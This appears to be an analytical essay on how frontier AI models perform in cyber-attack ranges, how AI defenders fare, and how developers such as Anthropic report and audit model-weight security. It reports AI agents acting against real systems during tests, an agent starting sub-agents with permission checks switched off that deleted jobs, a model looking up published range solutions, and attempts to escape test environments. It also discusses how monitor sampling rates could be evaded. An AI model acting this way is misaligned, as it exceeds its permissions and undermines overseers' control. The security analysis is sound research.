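The attack on Hugging Face happened only once, so nobody can know whether a faster weekend response would have changed the outcome. Researchers can study such questions in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, accounts and security tools. They can reset the range after each attack and run it again with one thing changed. If an attacker keeps succeeding until the researchers add a defender, and then keeps failing, the defender is probably the cause.

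Researchers score an attack by the steps it completes, the machines it takes over or the flags it collects, which are short secret texts hidden on the machines. Scores can mislead when the attacker is an AI model with internet access. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had to discard a run that collected 19 of 27 flags because the model had looked up published solutions. A model can also attack targets outside the range. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a test it ran in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cutting the range off from the internet prevents both problems but also removes information a real attacker would have.

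### Thirty-two steps with nobody on guard

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network in which the attacker already has a foothold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which resembles a theft of model weights. The attacker must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

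AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

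In only ten attempts each, two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, a simulated industrial site, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished it, so the improvement was probably real.

A failed attempt may also mean only that the testers stopped too soon. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A well-funded attacker could therefore get further with the same model than a tester on a fixed budget.

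The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alert, such as noisily scanning every machine. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### A hardened network where nobody read the alerts

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with no deliberately planted way in. It published the test results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five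 hours*.

The simulated company had separate Windows networks for office work, management and research. The models started without a login and had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

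Twelve successes in 12 runs is much stronger evidence than three in ten. By the same calculation as for a series of clean red-team exercises, the true success rate is at least 78% at 95% confidence. That rate applies only to this network and these conditions:

| Condition in the test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Customers of the public service would face refusals and monitoring |
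| A router error let the models reach protected internal services directly | They could skip the break-in through the outer servers |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Some passwords may have been easier to steal |
| Endpoint protection was on, but the range had no SOC and no responders | No person or AI investigated alerts or removed the attacker |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Attackers had fewer weaknesses to exploit than in most companies |

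Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the last probably made it harder. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better tools or a larger budget might improve it, but the models might do worse against a company with a staffed SOC.

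GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so it could finish in one night. Its median run took 15.4 hours, about a quarter of a 63-hour weekend. Zero Energy is therefore a fair test of a company that has alarms but does not check them over the weekend.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports that caution. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

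Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, although the model solved AISI's hardened network every time. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened", so a buyer of security services should ask which defences were running.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges but never solved Zero Energy. Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If an attacker must complete 32 independent steps without retries, a 94% success rate per step gives a 14% chance of finishing, while 99% gives 72%. Models can retry, so these figures are not forecasts, but a modest gain on short tasks could still turn a model that nearly always fails at long attacks into one that usually succeeds.

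### What happens when someone defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of a defender directly. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for 60 minutes at a time, with and without AI defenders. The table gives the number of flags it collected:

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
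| An AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker used the same flaw on a neighbouring machine, but a defender with control of the whole network stopped the attack completely for less than $7 per session.

But on the larger network, the defenders stopped the attack by blocking incoming connections to every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. They earned points for the flags they protected and lost none for the interrupted service. At an AI company, the same response might stop a training run or cut off every customer. A fairer test would include ordinary users and penalise the defenders for interrupting them.

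In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran longer contests on two more realistic networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network ten times, imitating five known hacker groups. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half of the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half.

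| | Enterprise network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | About 20 machines, with few internal barriers | About 15 machines, in strictly separated parts |
| Runs in which the attacker took over machines | 10 of 10, with 2 to 12 machines each | 1 of 10, with 2 machines, after the defender's session had ended |
| Runs in which the defender noticed the attack | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10; three others had no usable detection time |
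| Time to detection, when it happened | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 10 to 90 minutes |

Prompt detection helps only if the defender can then remove the attacker. On the enterprise network, the fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run with the worst outcome, in which the attacker took over all 12 machines.

The defenders' own tools often helped the attacker. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program that defenders use to inspect and control computers, usually by using preset passwords that the defender had not changed. A defender's security script also left a readable password on a machine, and the attacker found it. Balassone and colleagues think changing preset passwords on the security tools was the most effective single defence. An AI company should protect the accounts that control tools like Velociraptor as well as it protects those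 that can read its model weights.

The researchers credit the military network's internal barriers for its better results, but the two networks also differed in other ways. In earlier tests, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over the military network, compared with four hours for the enterprise network. An attacker with five and a half hours might therefore have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues respond that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating old scans well before the end. That makes lack of time a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much the defender contributed.

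The 48 hours are still valuable to a company. Responders who need six hours to find and remove an intruder would lose the enterprise network but save the military one. The only loss on the military network came after the defender had stopped work, a small example of why networks need cover at all hours.

These attackers also did not disguise their network traffic or erase their traces, although some of the groups they imitated are known for doing so. A more careful attacker might go unnoticed more often than these results suggest. Alias Robotics, whose staff led both studies, develops alias2-mini, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that a small model can defend a network.

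### Tests of alarms and of the people who read them

AISI had an AI agent look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own systems, with the same detection tools as the originals. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. AISI also used a more advanced monitoring system, so the result is a reason not to rely on a single basic product, but it is weak evidence about such products in general.

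A company can repeat this test with its own agent and products, but it should count false alarms as well as missed attacks. Attackers can also adapt to a product. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges that other researchers can use to repeat the tests, models altered their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines.

Tests of human responders are harder to run because people differ from one another and can't be reset between attacks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with five people who had experience reading logs. Three faced one type of simulated attacker and two faced another. All five worked from a single dashboard and chose from a fixed list of actions. Five people are too few to tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or from the individuals.

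The set-up also removed much of what responders do in practice, such as phoning a colleague to ask about a strange login. But they knew that they had been asked to respond to an intrusion, whereas an analyst on a night shift may see hundreds of harmless alerts before the one that matters. Results from a short, focused test may therefore overstate how well responders would do on a real shift.

A company could learn more by giving its analysts recorded alerts, some real and some false, and having each analyst handle half of them with AI help and half without. It would record the share of real attacks they recognise, the false alarms they escalate and the time they take. It would need about 290 real attacks handled with AI help and 290 without to reliably detect a rise in the share recognised from 70% to 80%, or more if the same few analysts judge them all. A trial with 20 attacks could reveal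 only a very large effect.

Such a trial should include alerts on which the AI's advice is wrong. Otherwise, an analyst who accepts every suggestion will look as good as one who checks them, and the company won't find out until the AI dismisses an alert about a real theft.

### What a small group can now buy

RAND classifies attackers largely by the number of skilled people behind an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost $168, so the $1 million budget at the top of OC3 would pay for almost 6,000 runs, and the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would pay for five.

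The price excludes two things an attacker would need: a way into the target's network and a capable model without safeguards. But criminals can try to obtain such a model by getting round a commercial service's safeguards, or by reaching a restricted model through somebody else's account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given to a contractor.

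Criminals can also wait for a downloadable open-weight model of similar ability. In 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and it later found narrower gaps. The NCSC now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would not have to wait, and could use the model for the next theft.

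Real operations already show some of this shift. *BlueSTAR* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. AI did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. If human labour were the only limit, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. Because the campaign was espionage, it is better evidence of what AI can add to a hacking operation than of what criminal gangs have gained.

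Zero-days may matter more than the saving in labour. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google Threat Intelligence Group report of the first documented case of AI developing a zero-day exploit. If models make zero-days cheap, a syndicate could have as many as Nevo expected only states to have, and layered defences would be much less effective against it.

AI does not supply a state's other advantages, such as legal cover and trained spies, so a syndicate with a better model is more likely to match a state in hacking skill than to become a full OC4 attacker. Limits on outgoing data remain useful, because even a more skilled attacker can't send more data through a cable than its hardware limit allows. Defences that depend on the attacker being slow or unskilled are more vulnerable.

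RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical software updates to production systems, while the NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours. *Closing the AI Security Gap* claims that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If 10 hours is typical, a company that takes the full seven days to update could be exposed for more than six of them.

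The NCSC also advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. RAND's scores date from 2024, so a company that meets SL3 should check which of its measures are based on attackers' 2024 skills. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further, arguing that developers should protect their riskiest internal models against at least OC4 attackers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

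One argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one working route, while defenders have to close them all. Results from the cyber ranges add evidence that models are quickly getting better at attacks. In April, the best model finished an undefended network in three attempts out of ten, and by December two models were finishing a hardened one every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. AISI doesn't sell models, so its results are harder to dismiss as marketing.

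Models have been less impressive at finding attackers in logs. No model passed Simbian's benchmark, and the best found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour (Security Today, 2026). But in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, models that controlled a network were good at locking it down, though not at keeping it usable.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that progress in AI helps both sides equally, since both can use the same models. Defenders have the further advantage that they can go first. When AISI tested its own systems, every model it used found weaknesses worth fixing. Suppose a network has ten hidden routes to the weights, and one run of a model finds each route with a 90% chance, independently of other runs. An attacker who runs the model once on an untouched network is almost certain to find a route. If the company runs the model first and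 closes every route it finds, the attacker's chance of finding one falls to

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)^10,

or 61%. After two runs by the company it is 9%, and after three it is about 1%.

The calculation shows why a company should keep testing after it has fixed the first set of flaws, though it optimistically assumes that repairs work and create no new attack routes. Testing costs only $168 a run, but engineers may need weeks to repair the flaws the model finds, and an attacker doesn't have to do that work.

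Unlike other companies, a frontier developer can test its own network with a new model before anyone outside has access. If open-weight models take another four to six months to catch up, the developer has that long to fix the weaknesses it finds. But a dishonest employee with access to the same model could start looking for those weaknesses on the same day as the developer.

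## What developers report and what outsiders can check

A developer can try a new model on its own network before anyone else has it, but outsiders learn the results only if the developer shares them. Companies describe security measures they plan to take and measures they say they have taken, but outsiders have confirmed few of either. Anthropic is a useful example because it set itself a security standard meant to stop many of the same attackers as RAND's SL3 and has published several accounts of its progress.

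### The standard of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, the company applied the policy's third tier of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this tier, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones. Anthropic described ASL-3 as suitable for defending against sophisticated non-state attackers.

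Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need extra review.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, but in 2025 it called these limits preliminary. It expected them to become tight enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

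Anthropic reported using central logs, automated alerts, network monitoring and honeypots to detect intruders. It said that outside specialists had simulated attacks, and that earlier audits of its planned ASL-3 controls had produced important suggestions for improving them. It did not publish how far the simulated attackers got or how long it took to detect them. It said little about incident response beyond the ability to block suspicious transfers, and it did not say in its account of the new measures whether staff monitor alerts around the clock.

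The company had 5.2% of its employees in "security and security-adjacent roles", just above the 5% that RAND asks of larger companies at SL3. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and the company would fall short if three of them did work that RAND would not count as security.

Outside auditors had confirmed part of this programme. Anthropic held several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, which requires an auditor to test whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The auditor can confirm, for example, that managers approved requests for access. The audit isn't designed to show whether a syndicate could get past the controls.

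### From a list of measures to a goal

Anthropic had earlier been more specific about the measures it expected to use, in a non-binding plan from October 2024 that its policy page still displays (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to use a range of outside red teams to simulate dishonest employees and attacks through software suppliers. It also planned to have an in-house team with incident response experience, written procedures for investigating alerts, and honeypots containing fake model weights.

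Earlier editions of the policy combined goals with lists of required controls. Anthropic called those lists "overly rigid" in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company kept the goal of being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights, but now decides for itself how to meet it.

A goal has advantages over a list, which can go out of date and which a company can follow without becoming secure. Many of RAND's experts doubted that honeypots work, so a company forced to install them might spend money that would do more good elsewhere.

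But a goal is much harder for an outsider to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a honeypot exists, but to check whether a system is "highly protected", they must judge how it would fare against attacks that have not happened. "Most attackers" is also vague. If 90 of every 100 attackers are amateurs, a company could stop most attackers without stopping a single syndicate. Anthropic's list of the groups it means to stop removes much of that ambiguity, but does not specify how often the defences must succeed.

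A policy could instead specify a test and let the company choose its security tools. For example, it could require an outside team to try each year to take a marker file stored beside the weights, starting from an engineer's account. The company could then replace its honeypots with something better, and outsiders could still compare results from year to year.

### Whom the standard leaves out

ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and some insiders. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later.

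Anthropic classifies insiders by their access rather than their skill. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The standard therefore does not cover a dishonest researcher who already works with the weights, even if he has little skill.

RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so it is not equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 despite the shared number. Anthropic also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Nevo expects attackers in RAND's OC3 class to start acquiring zero-days, so some of the most capable of them might fall outside ASL-3 too.

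A company can meet a narrow standard and remain at considerable risk. Suppose the standard covers only outsiders, who have a 4% chance of stealing the weights in a year, and insiders with access have an independent 3% chance. The total risk is about 7%. If new defences cut the outsiders' chance to 1%, the company can truthfully report great progress against outsiders, but the total risk is still about 4%, mostly from insiders.

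The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not claim its defences against these insiders are good enough. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for a researcher acting alone, and the company said in 2025 that it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders.

### The dispute over cloud providers

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security policy, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, so the weights have to be on those machines. Habryka reasoned that the policy covers espionage teams inside these cloud companies, which have their own AI businesses and control the buildings and hardware. He doubted that Anthropic could stop such teams.

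Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied on the forum that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether Anthropic's protections would stop a cloud company that turned against its customer. Anthropic replied that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. This addresses the charge that Anthropic had exempted its suppliers, but only partly addresses Habryka's question, because a cloud company's insider programme is meant to catch dishonest employees and would do little against the company's own management.

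Much therefore depends on whether "corporate espionage teams" includes the company that owns the machines. Habryka reads the phrase as including it, which fits the wording because the policy makes no exception for suppliers. On a narrower reading, the phrase means outsiders who have to break in, and betrayal by a supplier is a separate risk that contracts and the prospect of ruinous lawsuits help control.

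Neither side published a test. Habryka gave an informed opinion about systems he could not inspect. Clinton had access to Anthropic's systems but was defending his own work. An auditor could make progress by asking which of a cloud company's employees could reach unencrypted weights, how many would have to cooperate, and whether Anthropic would receive an alert.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

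Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect in May. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Since version 3.2, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewer.

The Risk Report published with Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy still excludes insiders with lasting access to the weights from the scope of ASL-3. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy itself as requiring protection against insiders and as recommending that the industry guard even against chief executives, at RAND's SL4. The Risk Reports are the better source for what Anthropic claims today, because a recommendation to the industry does not describe the company's own defences.

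Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of it, finds that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day attacks are still out of scope. Anthropic admits that it can't stop these attackers. It says no other frontier developer can either, but that is an opinion, since it can't inspect their systems.

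Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computers at several providers whose security varies and attackers are gaining better AI tools. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as the company checks its customers more closely and makes it harder to copy a model by training on its answers.

The report lists ten main controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly logins for powerful accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. In February, it had marked only one such redaction, and readers could see that it applied to two-person approval.

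### Listed controls that were not running

The incidents in the August report are more informative than the list. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says they did not reach any weights. But it had taken the company about two weeks to notice, so a developer that publishes a "response time" would need to state when it started counting.

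In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of this activity was monitored, and Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It would not have had that sign of an intruder who copied files without deleting anything.

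A third failure concerned the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

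These filters do not protect model weights, but the case shows why an auditor should test controls as well as read about them. Anthropic had made the filters central to its ASL-3 announcement, and they worked on other traffic, so an auditor who asked only for proof that they existed would have missed the gap. A harmless test request sent from a contractor's account would have revealed it.

### Changes after the summer's incidents

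In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that Claude models had broken into or acted against real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first cases to a test environment run by an outside company and mistakenly left open to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them.

Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security effort in April, because it considered Mythos capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers and because its monitoring had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reports cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and making activity on individual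 machines more visible. The default block is stronger than the preliminary limits of 2025, though Anthropic does not say how many exceptions it allows.

After the incidents, it also added software that recognises when a model under test is trying to escape. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping their tests on 19 July, and an automatic stop addresses that kind of delay.

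Anthropic's search for past incidents resembled a threat hunt. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Staff collecting files for METR then discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

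The first search was a poor basis for counting incidents because nobody had checked that it covered all the relevant records. Preparation for an outside review, not the review itself, exposed the mistake.

Anthropic says in its public roadmap, updated in October, that it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of intruders or dishonest staff. It has also tried running its main work on isolated networks, and plans to soon move some systems that run models onto such networks.

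The roadmap lists "world-class internal red-teaming" as finished, which could mislead someone looking for evidence about weight theft. Anthropic built an automated system that found ways past its biological-weapons filters and matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. That is an impressive test of the filters, but it doesn't show outsiders whether a red team could steal the weights.

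### What other developers have said

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) said that SpecterOps, a security company OpenAI had hired, was continuously attacking its office, cloud and production systems to test detection and response and to find flaws. OpenAI did not publish the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that it was expanding its monitoring of internal agents and strengthening its security. On 7 August 2026, it paused internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules.

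The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is meant to stop lone professionals, the class of attacker just below syndicates. Google also owns Mandiant, so it has experienced threat hunters and incident responders, but this doesn't show how it uses them to protect model weights.

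xAI has made the broadest claim with the least support. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 states that its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. If true, that would cover most of what SL3 aims for. But a claim of success needs more evidence than a list of controls, and xAI offered no test results with it.

| Developer | Measure or claim | Status |
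|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside red teams and honeypots | Promised in 2024, reported done in 2025; no results published |
| Anthropic | Routine security controls | Partly confirmed by auditors through certifications |
| Anthropic | Outgoing traffic blocked by default | Reported done in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Tested by an outsider, who found weaknesses |
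| Anthropic | Central records searched by AI | Promised for January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Continuous attacks by SpecterOps | Reported done in 2025; no results published |
| OpenAI | More monitoring after July 2026 | Reported under way |
| OpenAI | Account of what its agents did to Hugging Face | Largely confirmed by METR, Redwood and the victim |
| Google DeepMind | Security matched to RAND levels | Recommended for future models |
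| xAI | Security sufficient against non-state attackers | Claimed; no test published |

An outside tester from METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The monitoring is aimed more at AI agents than at human intruders, but this test comes closest to the kind of evidence that the other claims lack.

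Threat hunting and overnight incident response are the hardest to assess from public statements. The most useful figure would be the time between a 3 a.m. alert and the first decision by a person, but none of the statements in the table includes it.

### What laws let outsiders examine

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories must set a "security goal" naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code also lists ways to check the defences, such as red-teaming, security reviews, endpoint detection and a team that handles incidents. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

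An examiner under the Code could therefore start with the scope. If a company leaves out insiders with access to the weights, the examiner could ask how that fits a goal that must include insider threats. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines, so it could ask for the red team's full report. That would be a much stronger check than a public summary, although the public might not see the answers.

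California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. This matters because a company's most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

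SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The state could compare what a company did with what it had promised, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on internal use of models. If he is right, a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy might not be a breach of the law.

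The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A syndicate could steal a model and keep it for a year without the company having to report the theft, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to count thefts.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors can test the defences or only compare a company's paperwork with its framework. The White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, also provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

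| Arrangement | What an examiner could look at | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the security goal covers insiders; evidence from red teams and incident handling | Companies may choose alternative measures |
| SB 53 | Whether the company follows its published framework | No audit; theft alone need not be reported |
| Illinois audits | Whether practice matches the company's commitments, and perhaps whether defences work | Start in 2028 |
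| White House accord | Internal controls and the board's oversight | Voluntary |

Auditors also need something precise to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the level into 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue that many auditors already use. The controls address 31 attack methods, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. An auditor could now report, for example, that a company has 240 of the 262 controls in place, which is clearer than "close to SL3". But a count treats all controls as equally important, and the missing 22 might include one as important as the limit on outgoing data.

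Investors provide a further check. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A listed company can face lawsuits if it misleads its shareholders, so it has a reason not to exaggerate its security, but also a reason to warn of every possible risk. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Such a warning protects the company legally but doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of a theft.

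### What reviewers can see and publish

Anthropic has given METR more access than it gives the public, mostly to check whether Anthropic's models might act against human wishes. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had cut from the public version of a pilot report and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) also drew on unpublished evidence in its review of a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

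These reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) examined another part of the company's case, the claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research dangerously. Even in its updated review, METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Access has varied, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators. None of this work tested whether someone could steal the weights.

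A company's power to veto publication does less harm to the value of a published review than it may seem. Suppose half of all companies have adequate security, and a reviewer approves 90% of the adequate ones and 30% of the others. A company with one favourable review then has a 75% chance of being adequate, whether or not it could have suppressed an unfavourable one. However, the public doesn't learn of unfavourable reviews that are suppressed, because a suppressed review looks the same as no review.

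The greater danger is that a company tries several reviewers and publishes only the best result. With three independent reviews, 99.9% of adequate companies would get at least one approval, but so would 66% of inadequate ones. A company that published an approval would then have only a 60% chance of being adequately secure. Companies should therefore announce each review before it begins.

### Secrecy and disclosure

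Security staff have a strong case for keeping some details secret. If attackers know which endpoint software a company uses, they can buy a copy and practise until it no longer detects them. In one CISA exercise, a product the red team did not know blocked the team's first programs. In another, the SILENTSHIELD team read its victim's monitoring rules and adapted to them.

The usual reply is that a good defence should work even if the attacker knows how it works. Encryption meets this standard because only the key has to be secret, and so does a cable that can carry only so much data. Alarms meet it less well because they nearly always have blind spots, and a syndicate that has to find them itself must spend time and risk detection.

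Anthropic reports that it checks all of some kinds of internal AI activity, and 25%, 5%, 0.2% or less of others. If software examines a random 0.2% of exchanges, it has only an 18% chance of examining any part of an attack that consists of 100 exchanges. Publishing the rates lets outsiders calculate this chance, but it also lets attackers do so and learn which kind of activity to imitate.

Anthropic withheld the simple ways to disable the monitoring, partly to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Publishing the sampling rate but not these methods seems sensible, because the public can use the rate to judge how much protection to expect, while the methods would mainly help someone who wanted to switch the monitoring off.

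Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who would press the company to fix them. Some detection times are known only because an incident became public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models were on the internet for several days before the company realised. Outsiders can't tell whether a company with no public incidents would be faster or slower.

### Confidential results with a public summary

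A middle course would give an independent auditor everything and the public a short summary. Bank regulators do something similar when they receive full test results and publish only general findings. For an AI company, the division might look like this:

| Subject | What the auditor receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every system, account and location tested | The attackers imitated, the access they started with and the attackers left out |
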